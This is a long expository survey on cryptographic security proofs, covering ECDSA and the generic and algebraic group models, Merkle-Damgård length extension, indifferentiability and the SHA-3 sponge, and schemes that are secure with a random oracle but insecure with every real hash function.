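ECDSA is an elliptic-curve signature scheme used in Bitcoin and on the web. The signer has a secret number a and a public key gᵃ. To sign a message m, the signer picks a random k and computes t = f(gᵏ), where f takes the x-coordinate of a point and reduces it modulo the group's order. The signature is t together with s = (H(m) + a·t)/k. The verifier uses s, t and the public key to recover gᵏ, and checks that f maps it to t.

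If someone replaces s with −s, the verifier recovers g⁻ᵏ instead of gᵏ. On an elliptic curve, these points are mirror images with the same x-coordinate, so the check still passes. Anyone who sees a valid signature can therefore make a second one on the same message. A strongly unforgeable scheme prevents this, so ECDSA is not strongly unforgeable. Yet Stern and colleagues noticed in 2002 that Brown's security proof for ECDSA in the generic group model implies that it is.

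In *On the Provable Security of (EC)DSA Signatures*, Fersch, Kiltz and Poettering trace the error to the function f. Brown's proof applies f to random labels, and the labels of gᵏ and g⁻ᵏ are unrelated, so the proof idealizes f along with the group and loses the mirror symmetry. Brown replied that the paradigm "cannot be stretched to ridiculous lengths". Fersch and colleagues object that this kind of forgery matters in Bitcoin, and that Brown gives no reason why the proof of ordinary unforgeability does not also stretch the model too far.

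Their own proof keeps the real group and splits f into three steps. The first maps a point and its mirror image to the same value, and the last reduces modulo the group's order. The proof idealizes only the middle step, treating it as a random one-to-one function that the attacker can query in both directions. Under suitable assumptions about the hash function, they prove that ordinary forgery is as hard as finding discrete logarithms. The proof does not extend to strong unforgeability, which the signature scheme lacks.

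### Labels, handles and algebraic attackers

In Maurer's later version of the model, the attacker sees no labels. The oracle stores the group elements in a table, and the attacker asks for operations and equality tests on them by row number. Many papers treat this version and Shoup's as the same. Zhandry showed that a scheme that can be expressed in both is secure in one exactly when it is secure in the other, provided the game has a single attacker. This can fail when a game has several attackers who cannot communicate freely. For such a game, Zhandry gives an encryption scheme that is secure in Maurer's version but insecure in Shoup's and with every real group.

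Maurer's version also excludes many ordinary constructions. A standard pseudorandom generator computes gˣ, uses the resulting bits as the next exponent, and repeats. This is impossible in Maurer's version, where gˣ has no bits. For similar reasons, signature schemes don't exist there, although they exist in Shoup's version, where the random labels can serve as a random oracle. A proof that something is impossible in Maurer's version may show only that any construction of it must use the labels.

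Shoup's version also has gaps. Proofs usually make the labels much longer than necessary, so that an attacker cannot guess a valid one without a query. But some functions turn ordinary numbers directly into points on an elliptic curve. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Attention is still what you need*, proved that the version with long labels cannot capture groups that have such functions and in which computing gˣʸ from gˣ and gʸ is hard. Groth and Shoup's 2022 model for elliptic curves does capture them, and is strictly stronger.

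The algebraic group model, which Fuchsbauer, Kiltz and Loss proposed in 2018, lets the attacker see the real group elements and compute with them freely, but whenever it outputs a group element, it must also state how to build that element from the ones it received. For example, an attacker that receives g, gˣ and gʸ and outputs gˣʸ must also give numbers a, b and c with xy = a + b·x + c·y. A reduction can use these numbers to find a discrete logarithm. It flips a coin to decide whether to plant its challenge as gˣ or gʸ, and chooses the other exponent itself. If b differs from y, a reduction that planted its challenge as gˣ knows y and can solve for x = (a + c·y)/(y − b). If b equals y, a reduction that planted its challenge as gʸ can take b as the answer. The attacker cannot tell where the challenge is, so the reduction succeeds at least half as often as the attacker does.

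Such a proof covers index calculus, so for groups of integers modulo a prime it is more informative than a generic proof. It still assumes that discrete logarithms are hard. Zhandry points out that no known attack on elliptic curves without pairings is algebraic but not generic, so the practical gain there is unclear.

The restriction on outputs can also exclude a working attack. Zhandry describes a scheme for authenticating messages whose secret key includes two numbers, u and v. The scheme runs each message as a program on u and v, puts the output in the message's tag, and accepts any tag that contains gᵘ·hᵛ, where g and h are public. An attacker can request the tag of a program that computes gᵘ·hᵛ and use it to forge a tag for any other message. An algebraic attacker would have to state u and v, and the program's output is too short to reveal both.

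Katz, Zhang and Zhou showed in 2022 that a hardness result in the algebraic model does not always imply one in Shoup's version of the generic model, as researchers had long assumed it did. Jaeger and Mohan (2025), in *Generic and Algebraic Computation Models*, recovered the implication for most published analyses by using Maurer's version instead. Many algebraic proofs also assume a random oracle. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Hashing in Generic Groups*, found an encryption scheme that has such a proof but cannot exist in Maurer's version, even with a random oracle added. They extended the model so that the oracle can take and return group elements, and showed that all known algebraic proofs carry over to the extended model.

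### How much structure an attack needs

Corrigan-Gibbs, Henzinger and Wu write in *The Structured Generic-Group Model* that a generic lower bound means "any fast algorithm must be non-generic". They also measure how much structure a faster algorithm has to exploit. In their model, the attacker can multiply certain labels without a query, as if they were small integers. If a fraction δ of the labels has this structure, an attacker who makes T queries in a group of prime order p succeeds with probability of order T²/p + δ·T, so a successful attack takes roughly √p or 1/δ queries, whichever is smaller.

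For p near 2²⁵⁶, structure in fewer than one in 2¹²⁸ elements does not help the attacker much. But if one element in a trillion has usable structure, the guarantee falls from about 2¹²⁸ queries to about a trillion. For attackers who are generic except that they can factor integers with only small prime factors, the bound nearly matches the number of group operations in basic index calculus. The bound becomes trivial if the attacker can factor every element, because δ is then close to 1. It is a long-standing open question whether a fast method of factoring integers would also make discrete logarithms modulo a prime fast to compute.

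The usual claim that a 256-bit elliptic curve gives 128 bits of security thus combines Shoup's theorem with the observation that nobody has published a way to exploit the coordinates of points on well-chosen curves. That may change. Anthropic and OpenAI named no algorithm when they announced the weaknesses they had found in deployed cryptography. A few days earlier, Constantin (2026) reported in the news article *Prince* that the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda read new guidance from the US National Security Agency as a sign that 256-bit curves may be broken. Neither company has confirmed his inference. A classical attack that beat the bound on these curves would have to use the coordinates, and Shoup's theorem would still be true.

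## Length extension and indifferentiability: when a hash built from parts can stand in for a random oracle

The proofs for Full Domain Hash and Schnorr signatures treat the hash function as a single object that accepts messages of any length. Designers build real hash functions by repeatedly applying a smaller function that accepts only fixed-size inputs. The way they chain these steps can allow attacks that are impossible against a random oracle, even if the smaller function is ideal.

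### The Merkle-Damgård construction

MD5, SHA-1 and SHA-256 all follow a design that Ralph Merkle and Ivan Damgård published in 1989. Its building block is a compression function f, which combines an n-bit state with one block of the message and returns a new n-bit state. In SHA-256 the state has 256 bits and a block has 512. The hash is computed in four steps:

1. Pad the message with a one bit, some zeros and the message's length, so that it fills a whole number of blocks m₁, m₂, and so on.
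2. Start from a fixed public state y₀.
3. For each block in turn, compute yᵢ = f(yᵢ₋₁, mᵢ).
4. Output the last state as the digest.

If f is collision resistant, so is the whole hash, and the proof is a reduction in the standard model. Suppose two different messages have the same digest. If their lengths differ, their last blocks differ too, because those contain the lengths, so the last call to f returned the same state for two different inputs, which is a collision in f. If their lengths are equal, the messages still differ somewhere, so comparing the two computations backwards from the end leads to a step where f received different inputs and returned the same state, which is again a collision.

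### Forging a tag without the key

A message authentication code (MAC) is a tag that lets two parties who share a secret key check that nobody has altered a message. A simple way to make one is to hash the key followed by the message. If the hash is a random oracle, this tag is secure. The tags an attacker has seen contain no information about the hash of any other string, and the attacker can't query the oracle for a new message's tag without first guessing the key.

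With a Merkle-Damgård hash, the attacker doesn't need the key. MD5, for example, has 64-byte blocks. If the key has 8 bytes and the message *m* has 100, the padding adds 20 bytes to make two full blocks, and the tag is the state after the second block. An attacker who has seen *m* and its tag can forge a tag on a longer message:

1. Write down the 20 bytes of padding, p. They depend only on the total length of key and message.
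2. Choose any extension x.
3. Set MD5's internal state to the tag and continue the computation over x, with the padding that a message of the new total length would have.
4. Send *m*, p and x as one message, with the resulting state as its tag.

The verifier hashes the key, *m*, *p* and *x*. After two blocks the hash state equals the old tag, and the verifier then repeats the attacker's computation, so it accepts the forgery. This is called a length-extension attack. The forged message has 20 bytes of padding in the middle, which matter only if the program that reads the message rejects them. In the Cryptopals programming exercise *Break a SHA-1 keyed MAC using length extension*, students load a SHA-1 tag back into the function's 32-bit registers and forge a message ending in ";admin=true".

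Coron, Dodis and colleagues (2007), in *Merkle-Damgård Revisited*, point out that the attack works with any compression function f, even an ideal one. It is therefore generic with respect to f, but not with respect to the hash as a whole. The attack falls outside a security proof that idealizes the whole hash, but a proof that idealizes only f has to cover it.

Thai Duong and Juliano Rizzo found this flaw in Flickr, a photo-sharing site that claimed to host more than 3.6 billion images. They described it in *MD5 hash extension attack breaks API authentication of Flickr and others* (Rizzo, 2009), a message to a security mailing list. Outside applications signed each request to Flickr with the MD5 hash of an 8-byte secret followed by the request's arguments. By extending a signature, an attacker could send arbitrary valid requests in the name of any application. Combined with other vulnerabilities,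 this gave access to the accounts of users who had authorized an application. Duong and Rizzo notified Flickr on 5 September and published on 29 September, after Flickr had promised a fix.

They also listed, but did not test, ten other sites whose documentation described the same signing process. Of these, Remember The Milk replied that it was not vulnerable, and Voxel changed its system. Vimeo tried to fix the problem by requiring a particular parameter to come first in each request, but Rizzo noted that an attacker could satisfy this rule and still append data. MD5 already had known collisions, but the attack didn't use them and would have worked just as well with SHA-256.

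HMAC, the usual remedy, hashes the key and message, then hashes the result together with the key. The attacker sees only the outer digest and so cannot continue the inner computation. Another remedy is to publish only part of the final state. SHA-384 omits 128 of its state's 512 bits, and an attacker would have to guess them all. SHA-224 omits only 32, so each guess has about a one in four billion chance of being right.

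### Flaws of structure and flaws of a particular function

Merkle-Damgård hashes also differ from random oracles in how easily an attacker can find many messages with the same digest. In 2004 Antoine Joux showed that finding many takes little more work than finding two. The attacker finds two blocks that lead from the starting state to the same new state, then two more that lead from there to another shared state, and so on. After four steps, the attacker can form 16 messages with the same digest by choosing one block from each pair. For a 256-bit hash this takes about 2¹³⁰ evaluations of f, whereas finding 16 such messages with a random oracle takes more than 2²⁴⁰ queries.

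Long messages also make second preimages easier to find, because an attacker can aim for any of the intermediate states instead of only the last. In the SHA-3 standard, NIST rates the strength of SHA-256 against this attack at 256 bits minus the base-2 logarithm of the number of blocks in the message. For a one-gigabyte file, that is 232 bits. The truncated function SHA-512/256 has the full 256 bits of strength.

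These attacks would work even with an ideal compression function, but the collisions in MD5 and SHA-1 came from flaws in the compression functions. Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues published collisions for MD5 in 2004, and a team from CWI Amsterdam and Google produced the first for SHA-1 in 2017. Both groups traced how small differences between two messages pass through the function's steps, and chose messages in which the differences cancel. A different way of chaining the blocks would not have prevented these collisions. The chaining does make them more useful to an attacker, because once two messages with the same number of blocks reach the same state, they still collide after the attacker adds the same ending to both.

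### Indifferentiability

Fixing length extension doesn't guarantee that a construction has no other structural flaw. Maurer, Renner and Holenstein (2003), in *Indifferentiability, Impossibility Results on Reductions, and Applications to the Random Oracle Methodology*, proposed a general criterion. It uses a distinguisher, a program that has to work out which of two worlds it is in:

- In the real world, f is ideal. The distinguisher can query both f and the hash function built from it.
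- In the ideal world, the hash function is a random oracle H. A program called the simulator answers the queries meant for f. The simulator can query H, but it does not see the distinguisher's queries to H.

The construction is indifferentiable from a random oracle if, with some efficient simulator, every efficient distinguisher has only a negligible advantage. The advantage is the difference between the distinguisher's probabilities of answering "real" in the two worlds.

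This criterion is much stronger than requiring the hash's outputs to look random, because the distinguisher can also query f. Anyone can compute SHA-256's compression function and use it to recompute a digest step by step. The simulator must therefore invent answers for f that produce the same digests as H when combined in this way, even though H was chosen independently of f.

The criterion is useful because of a composition theorem. Suppose a scheme is secure with a random oracle in a game with one attacker, and we replace the oracle with an indifferentiable construction. Let A be any attacker on the new scheme, who may query f. We can build an attacker B on the original scheme that runs A and uses the simulator to answer A's queries to f. B's running time is A's plus the time the simulator takes to answer those queries. A's probability of winning exceeds B's by at most the distinguishing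 advantage, because otherwise the game and A together would form a successful distinguisher. Since B can't win with more than negligible probability, neither can A.

The proof of the original scheme therefore carries over unchanged, as long as f is ideal. Maurer and colleagues also proved a converse, that replacing the random oracle with a construction that fails the criterion makes some cryptosystem less secure.

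Plain Merkle-Damgård is not indifferentiable from a random oracle. Ignoring padding, Coron and colleagues give a distinguisher that makes three queries. It queries the hash on a one-block message m₁ and receives u, queries f on the state u and a second block m₂, and then queries the hash on m₁ followed by m₂. In the real world the last two answers are always equal. In the ideal world the simulator receives u and m₂ but not m₁, so it can't query H for the digest it needs to match. It can only guess, with probability 2⁻ⁿ of being right.

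Hashing a message with an ordinary collision-resistant function h and then applying an ideal f to the result also fails to be indifferentiable from a random oracle, because the simulator receives only h(*m*) and cannot recover *m*. In many random oracle proofs for encryption, the reduction obtains the attacker's inputs from its oracle queries. With this construction, it would get h(*m*) from the queries to f instead of *m*.

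### Repairs to Merkle-Damgård

Coron and colleagues proved that four small changes make the construction indifferentiable when f is ideal. Suppose a distinguisher makes q queries on messages of up to L blocks. Ignoring constant factors, the repairs and their bounds are:

- **Prefix-free encoding.** Encode messages so that no encoded message is the beginning of another, for instance by putting the length in the first block. The advantage is at most L²q²/2ⁿ.
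- **Truncation.** Drop s bits of the final state. The bound is L²q²/2ˢ.
- **A separate last step.** Apply a second, independent ideal function to the final state. With an n-bit output, the bound is again L²q²/2ⁿ.
- **Hashing twice.** Put a block of zeros before the message, hash it, and hash the digest again. This resembles HMAC without a key, and the bound is L²q²/2ⁿ if a block is at least as long as the state.

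For example, when messages have exactly two blocks and each step has its own ideal function, such a simulator answers queries to the first function at random and records the answers. A query to the second function contains a state and a block. If the state matches a recorded answer, the simulator can reconstruct the whole message, so it queries H and returns the digest. Otherwise, it returns a random value. The distinguisher can detect the simulator only if two recorded states collide or if the distinguisher guesses an intermediate state that it never requested. This happens with probability at most 2q²/2ⁿ.

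In plain Merkle-Damgård, the digest of a short message is also an intermediate state of a longer one, so the distinguisher can get that state from a query to H that the simulator has no record of. A prefix-free encoding prevents this. Truncation instead gives the distinguisher only part of the state, which works only if enough bits can be dropped. Dropping 256 bits from SHA-512 gives a useful bound, but SHA-1's 160-bit output is too short for this approach.

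The compression functions of SHA-1 and SHA-256 resemble the formula f(x, y) = E_y(x) ⊕ x, where E is a block cipher (an encryption function for fixed-size blocks), the message block y is its key, and ⊕ is exclusive-or. This formula doesn't behave like a random oracle even if the cipher is ideal. Anyone can pick y and decrypt the all-zero block under y to get an x for which f(x, y) = x. With a random function, finding an input that maps to its own first part would take about 2ⁿ attempts. Coron and colleagues proved that all four repairs still work with this formula, provided the cipher is ideal.

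SHA-256 includes none of these repairs. *Salvaging Merkle-Damgård for Practical Applications* (Dodis, Ristenpart and Shrimpton, 2009) concludes that the SHA-family hashes of the time cannot replace a random oracle in general, even if their compression functions are ideal. The plain construction is adequate in schemes that only hash inputs of one fixed length, since such inputs are prefix-free. An engineer who uses SHA-256 in a scheme with a random oracle proof has to check for such a condition or apply one of the repairs.

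### The sponge and SHA-3

SHA-3, which NIST standardized in 2015, uses a different structure called a sponge. It is built from a permutation of a fixed-size state, which anyone can compute forwards and backwards. The state has an outer part of r bits (the rate) and an inner part of c bits (the capacity). To hash a message, the sponge starts with a state of all zeros, XORs the first r-bit block of the message into the outer part, and applies the permutation. It repeats this for each remaining block, then reads the digest from the outer part. For a longer output, it applies the permutation again and reads more.

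SHA3-256 has a 1,600-bit state, with a rate of 1,088 bits and a capacity of 512. Its digest contains only 256 bits of the state, so an attacker who wants to extend a message lacks the other 1,344, including all 512 bits of the capacity. According to *Strengths of Keccak*, a page by the Keccak Team, which designed SHA-3, users can therefore compute a MAC just by putting the key before the message.

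In 2008, Bertoni, Daemen and colleagues proved in *On the Indifferentiability of the Sponge Construction* that the sponge is indifferentiable from a random oracle if the permutation is random. A distinguisher whose queries require N calls to the permutation in total has an advantage of at most about N(N + 1)/2ᶜ⁺¹. Their simulator tracks which states can be reached from the starting state, and by which message. When a query leads to a new reachable state, the simulator takes the outer part from H and picks an inner part that no reachable state has used. A real random permutation would occasionally repeat an inner part, with probability about i/2ᶜ at the i-th call, and adding up these probabilities gives the bound.

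For SHA3-256, an attacker who makes 2¹²⁸ calls has an advantage of at most about 2⁻²⁵⁷. The bound reaches one half only at about 2²⁵⁶ calls, which is roughly the work needed to find a preimage of a 256-bit digest by trial and error. NIST set the capacity of each SHA-3 hash function to twice its digest length, so the sponge structure doesn't weaken preimage resistance.

The bound covers only classical queries. A quantum attacker can query the permutation and its inverse on superpositions, and lazy sampling is especially difficult for permutations because their outputs depend on one another. Alagic, Carolan and colleagues (2025), in *The Sponge is Quantum Indifferentiable*, avoided this difficulty by writing the random permutation as a combination of another permutation and three random functions, for which quantum techniques already existed. For q queries on messages of up to L blocks, their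 bound on the attacker's advantage is of order L³·(q⁹/2ᵏ)^(1/4), where k is the smaller of r and c. For SHA3-256, k is 512, so even for short messages the bound becomes trivial at about 2⁵⁷ queries. The guarantee is far weaker than the classical one, though this doesn't imply an attack. All the post-quantum schemes that NIST had recently standardized use SHA-3 functions. Alagic and colleagues also found a gap in the earlier quantum proof for Merkle-Damgård. They expect similar ideas can repair it, probably with a looser bound.

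Both proofs assume a random permutation, while the one in SHA-3 is a fixed program of 24 rounds. Bertoni and colleagues stress that no such bound holds for a concrete permutation, and that their theorem rules out only attacks that ignore the permutation's specific properties. The proof replaces one ideal component, a function on messages of any length, with a smaller one, a permutation of 1,600 bits. Cryptanalysts can then concentrate on the permutation, because the theorem covers the rest of the design. If the designers of MD5 had used one of the repaired constructions, the theorem would have applied to their design with an ideal f, but the real f would still have had collisions.

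No construction can remove the ideal component entirely. Maurer and colleagues proved that nothing built from a finite public random string is indifferentiable from a random oracle. Choosing a hash function at random from a family amounts to publishing such a string. Their result gives another proof that some cryptosystems are secure with a random oracle but insecure with every real hash function.

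### The server that deletes the file

The composition theorem does not apply to every cryptosystem, although for several years cryptographers generally believed that it did. *Careful with Composition* (Ristenpart, Shacham and Shrimpton, 2011) gives a simple counterexample. A client stores a file M on a server and later wants to check that the server still has it. The client sends a random challenge C, the server appends C to M and returns the hash of the result, and the client compares this with the hash it computes itself.

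The check works with a random oracle. Suppose the file is a random string of p bits, the server keeps only n bits of information about it, the challenge has s bits and the digest has r bits. A server that makes q queries then passes with probability at most q/2^(p−n) + q/2ˢ + 1/2ʳ. The terms correspond to guessing the missing part of the file, guessing the challenge in advance and guessing the response. All three are negligible if the file is much longer than what the server keeps and the challenge and digest are long enough.

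If the oracle is replaced with a truncated Merkle-Damgård hash, which Coron and colleagues had proved indifferentiable, the server can pass the test without keeping the file. In the simplest case, M and C are one block each, and the hash is the first half of f(f(y₀, M), C). When the server receives the file, it computes Y = f(y₀, M), stores Y and deletes M. When the challenge arrives, it computes f(Y, C) and returns the first half, which is the answer the client expects. For a file of many blocks, the server processes the file in advance and keeps only the last state. With a hash built on SHA-512's compression function, it could store 64 bytes in place of a gigabyte.

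The proofs of indifferentiability and of the composition theorem are both correct, but the theorem does not apply because the game has two attackers. One sees the file and leaves a short note, and the other must answer the challenge from that note alone. The proof of the theorem would give each attacker a simulator to answer its queries to f. The first simulator records that Y came from M, but it can't pass the record on, because the record would contain the file. The second receives Y and C without having seen M, so it can't determine which digest to request from H. The distinguisher against plain Merkle-Damgård put its simulator in the same position.

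Many ordinary games also divide the attack into stages. For example, the attacker may choose two messages in one stage and guess which was encrypted in a later one. The theorem covers these games because the attacker can carry all its information, including the simulator's records, from one stage to the next. The theorem fails when the game limits what the stages can share. Ristenpart and colleagues list several such games, including ones for password-based protocols and for deterministic encryption, which uses no fresh randomness. Another game on their list defines non-malleability for hash functions, and it was the only formal definition they knew of that captured resistance to length extension.

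To show that indifferentiability alone cannot guarantee security in these games, they added a storage service to the ideal function f that let anyone save a string and retrieve it later. The addition doesn't affect indifferentiability, since a distinguisher can already store strings itself. But separated attackers can use the service to communicate, which breaks every scheme in some of these games. Nobody would build a hash function this way, so the result gives no attack on deployed schemes. The storage audit is more troubling because it only requires that the hash function can process a long input piece by piece, as hash functions normally can.

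### Repairs for separated attackers, and their cost

The audit is easy to fix. If the client hashes the challenge before the file, the server can't start hashing until the challenge arrives, so it needs the whole file. SafeStore, the storage system that inspired the example, already used this order. The composition theorem gives no reason to prefer it, because both orders are equally secure with a random oracle. A designer has to analyse the construction directly, as Ristenpart and colleagues did for a family of deterministic and related encryption schemes. They proved those schemes secure with many indifferentiable hash functions, but the proof was complicated because it had to work with the smaller ideal component.

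A more general remedy is a stronger criterion, reset indifferentiability, in which the distinguisher may erase the simulator's memory at any time and the simulator must still answer consistently. Under this criterion, a composition theorem holds for games with any number of separated attackers. But Ristenpart and colleagues proved that no hash function that compresses its input in a single pass can meet it, whatever ideal component the function uses. They left open whether a slower design that reads the message twice could succeed. Later work had ruled out extending a random oracle to longer inputs under this criterion by the time *(Quantum) Indifferentiability and Pre-Computation* (Carolan, Poremba and Zhandry, 2024) appeared.

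*Salvaging Indifferentiability in a Multi-stage Setting* (Mittelbach, 2013) keeps the original criterion and gives a condition, called unsplittability, under which the composition theorem holds again for a particular game and hash construction. The designer has to check this condition for each game, which is more work than applying a theorem that covers them all.

Even reset indifferentiability does not protect against attackers who prepare in advance. Carolan and colleagues considered a random function with a hidden trapdoor that lets anyone who knows it invert the function. A distinguisher with a limited number of queries almost never finds the trapdoor, so the function counts as indifferentiable from a random oracle. An attacker with unlimited time before the game can find the trapdoor and pass it on as short advice. Short advice gives no comparable help against a true random oracle.

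Their own version of the criterion splits both the distinguisher and the simulator into an unlimited preparation phase and a limited attack phase. They proved that a sponge that calls its permutation only once meets this version if its rate, r, is no larger than its capacity. To invert the function reliably, an attacker with S bits of advice and T classical queries then needs S·T to be about 2ʳ, the same lower bound as for a random oracle. SHA3-512's rate and capacity satisfy the condition, but SHA3-256's do not. The theorem covers only messages that fit in a single block.

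## Schemes that are secure with a random oracle and insecure with every real hash function

Even a hash function with no known weakness differs from a random oracle in that anyone can read the program that computes it. Canetti, Goldreich and Halevi (1998) proved in *The Random Oracle Methodology, Revisited* that this difference alone makes some schemes insecure with every hash function, even though they are secure with a random oracle.

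### One fixed function

The easy case is a scheme that is insecure with a single fixed function f, such as SHA-256. A party holds a secret. When it receives a message *m*, it queries the oracle on *m* and reveals the secret if the answer equals f(*m*). A random oracle with 256-bit outputs gives that answer with probability 2⁻²⁵⁶, so an attacker who sends 2⁸⁰ messages learns the secret with probability at most 2⁻¹⁷⁶. If an engineer replaces the oracle with f, the answer always matches, and the party reveals the secret on the first message.

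So no single function can replace the random oracle in every protocol. Bellare and Rogaway had excluded such examples by requiring the protocol to be independent of the hash function. We can try to enforce this by choosing the function only after the designer has fixed the protocol. A family of hash functions contains one function f_s for each k-bit string s, called the seed, and an efficient program computes f_s(x) from s and x. At set-up, someone picks s at random and publishes it, and everyone, including the attacker, then uses f_s. The strange rule no longer works, because its author would have to guess s in advance.

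### Correlation intractability

The outputs of f_s can't look random to an attacker who knows s and can compute them, but it may still be hard to find an input whose output has some rare property. The Fiat-Shamir transform needs this kind of hardness because a forger who can answer only one challenge must not be able to find a commitment that hashes to it.

Canetti and colleagues turned this into a general definition. A relation R is a set of pairs (x, y), where x is an input and y a possible output. It is evasive if no efficient program with access to a random oracle O can find an x for which (x, O(x)) is in R, except with negligible probability. For example, "the output is all zeros" is evasive, but "the output starts with a zero" is not, because about half of all inputs satisfy it.

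A family of functions f_s is correlation intractable if, for every evasive relation R, any efficient program given a random seed s has only a negligible probability of finding an x for which (x, f_s(x)) is in R.

No family meets this requirement if its functions accept inputs as long as their own seeds, even though the requirement covers only relations that are already hard to satisfy with a random oracle. Given any such family, let R consist of the pairs (s, f_s(s)) for all seeds s. Each x appears in at most one pair, so a random oracle with ℓ-bit outputs gives the matching y with probability at most 2^−ℓ, and R is evasive. But an attacker who knows the seed s of the real function can output s and succeed every time, because (s, f_s(s)) is in R by definition.

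This is a diagonal argument, in which each function receives its own description as input. It does not rule out weaker versions of the property that are limited to shorter inputs or to particular relations.

### A signature scheme that fails with one family

To turn the argument into an attack, Canetti and colleagues start with any secure signature scheme and the relation R for some family, and change two steps:

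1. To sign *m*, the signer queries the oracle on *m*. If (*m*, O(*m*)) is in R, the signer outputs the secret key. Otherwise it signs as before.
2. To check a signature on *m*, the verifier makes the same query. If the pair is in R, it accepts any signature. Otherwise it checks as before.

The altered scheme is still secure with a random oracle. Signing and verification differ from the original scheme only on messages that satisfy R, and a forger cannot feasibly find one because R is evasive. If an engineer replaces the oracle with a function from the family, the seed s becomes part of the public key. An attacker can then ask for a signature on s and receive the secret key. Even without a signing request, the attacker can forge a signature on s, because the verifier accepts any signature on that message.

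This gives a different bad scheme for each family, so an engineer could respond by choosing another family for that scheme. To rule this out, we need a single scheme that fails with every family.

### One scheme that fails with every family

The single scheme lets the attacker identify the hash function in the message. Every program has a number, which can be its code read as a number. The signer reads a message *m* as a pair (i, s), runs program number i with seed s on *m*, and outputs the secret key if the result equals O(*m*). If the real system uses SHA-256, the attacker requests a signature on the code of SHA-256, and the program's result equals O(*m*) because the same function produced both. With a random oracle, *m* still determines only one value that would reveal the key, and the oracle returns it with probability 2^−ℓ.

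The difficulty is that an efficient signer needs a fixed polynomial limit on its running time, but for every such limit there are efficient hash functions that take longer. The signer could not finish running them, so the test would not detect them. A limit of n^(log n) steps on an n-bit input eventually exceeds every polynomial, so it covers all efficient families of hash functions. But for n = 1,024 it allows 2¹⁰⁰ steps, so a signer who had to run the programs would not be efficient.

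Canetti and colleagues solved this by making the attacker do the computation and prove the result. They used Silvio Micali's computationally sound (CS) proofs, which convince a verifier that a program accepts an input within t steps. The verifier's work grows as a power of log t, which is only 100 when t = 2¹⁰⁰. The prover's work depends on the number of steps the program actually takes, even if t is much larger.

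In the final scheme, the signer reads a message as three parts, i, s and a proof π. It queries the oracle on x = (i, s) to get y, then checks whether π proves the claim that program i with seed s turns x into y within n^(log n) steps. If the proof is valid, the signer outputs the secret key, and the verifier, which runs the same check, accepts any signature. If a real hash function replaces the oracle, the attacker can set i and s to that function's program and seed. The claim is then true, and the attacker can prove it efficiently because the function is efficient. With a random oracle, the claim is almost certainly false, and nobody can feasibly find a valid proof of a false claim.

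Micali's CS proofs use a random oracle, so the scheme splits its oracle into three by adding different prefixes to the queries. It uses one part for the comparison, one for the proofs and one for the original signature scheme. The attack works even if CS proofs are not sound with a real hash function, because the attacker only has to prove a true claim, and true claims have valid proofs whichever function replaces the oracle.

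### What follows from the theorem

There is thus a signature scheme that is secure in the random oracle model, but whose signatures anyone can forge when any efficient family of hash functions replaces the oracle. Cryptographers call such a scheme uninstantiable. The result for signatures needs no unproven assumption, because a random oracle is enough to build the secure scheme that the proof starts from. For public-key encryption, Canetti and colleagues assume that some scheme is secure in the model. Their altered version of it leaves certain messages unencrypted and outputs the decryption key when given certain ciphertexts. For practically any cryptographic task, the same technique can alter almost any scheme that is secure in the model so that it stays secure there but has no secure instantiation.

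The theorem shows that a scheme with a random oracle proof can still have a structural flaw that makes it insecure with every efficient hash function. Many people had believed that such a proof rules out structural flaws, so that any attack on the deployed scheme must exploit a weakness of the particular hash function. Choosing a better function doesn't help, because every efficient function is non-random in the relevant sense, whereas Fiat and Shamir had held that a specialized attack would only show the function in use to be "demonstrably non-random". Bellare and Rogaway's independence condition, at least read literally, doesn't exclude the example either, because the scheme's definition doesn't depend on a particular hash function and its designer can specify it before anyone chooses one.

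The theorem does not show that any scheme in use is broken. Canetti and colleagues called their own schemes "unnatural" and did not claim that schemes in the literature were broken. The attack needs a signer that interprets messages as claims about programs and reveals the key when a claim is true, whereas Full Domain Hash only hashes the message and applies RSA. But the theorem does mean that a random oracle proof can justify deploying a scheme only with some further premise about the scheme or the hash function. The three authors disagreed so much about what to conclude that they published separate conclusions.

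### Standard constructions with unusual parts

Later examples have flaws that a designer would be less likely to notice. In 2003 Shafi Goldwasser and Yael Kalai found an example for the Fiat-Shamir transform, which is widely used. They constructed an artificial three-message identification protocol that is secure when run with a live verifier. The transform turns it into a signature scheme that is secure with a random oracle but forgeable with every real hash function.

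*On the (In)security of Fischlin's Paradigm* (Ananth, Bhaskar and colleagues) explains the main idea. After the transform, the verifier's only message is a hash of the prover's commitment, so anyone who has the hash function's code has the verifier's code. In 2001 Boaz Barak had designed protocols in which a prover with the verifier's code can pass without knowing the secret. Roughly, the prover commits to a program, the verifier sends a long random challenge, and the prover passes if it knows the secret or if the program it committed to predicts the challenge. No program fixed in advance can predict a live verifier's challenge, but after the transform a cheating prover can commit to the hash function's code, which computes the challenge exactly. Barak's protocols take more than three messages, so Goldwasser and Kalai needed further techniques to shorten the exchange.

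Their protocol is secure only against efficient cheaters. The example therefore leaves open whether the transform is safe for protocols in which even a cheater with unlimited computing power can't prove a false statement.

Ananth and colleagues attacked a different transform, by Marc Fischlin, which seemed to avoid the problem because it doesn't use the hash function to choose the challenges. The prover runs several copies of a three-message protocol. In each copy it tries one challenge after another until the hash of the exchange ends in a required number of zeros. In the counterexample, the prover may include the code of a hash function in its commitment. The protocol's verifier then accepts only the first challenge for which the supplied function produces the zeros, and it doesn't require knowledge of the secret. A cheating prover who supplies the code of the real hash function can therefore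 pass both the verifier's check and the test for zeros with the same challenge. Because the verifier runs the supplied code, the protocol must set a time limit in advance, and the attack works only for hash functions that finish within it. The limit can be long enough for SHA-1 and SHA-256.

Bellare, Boldyreva and Palacio (2003), in *An Uninstantiable Random-Oracle-Model Scheme for a Hybrid Encryption Problem*, found an example with no obvious flaw built into the scheme. People mostly use public-key encryption to send the shared key for a faster symmetric scheme. The security goal is for the symmetric encryption to stay secure when its key is sent this way. Hash ElGamal, a simple variant of ElGamal, meets this goal with a random oracle but fails with every real hash function. It resembles many other schemes that have random oracle proofs.

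### A ciphertext that runs the attacker's code

The Encrypt-with-Hash transform makes public-key encryption deterministic, so that the same message always gives the same ciphertext. It replaces the random bits used in encryption with a hash of the message and some public data. With a random oracle as the hash, this is secure for messages that are hard to guess. Brzuska, Farshim and Mittelbach showed in *Random-Oracle Uninstantiability from Indistinguishability Obfuscation* that no real hash function makes the transform secure in general if indistinguishability obfuscation exists. This kind of obfuscation rewrites programs so that nobody can tell which of two programs with the same behaviour a rewritten version came from.

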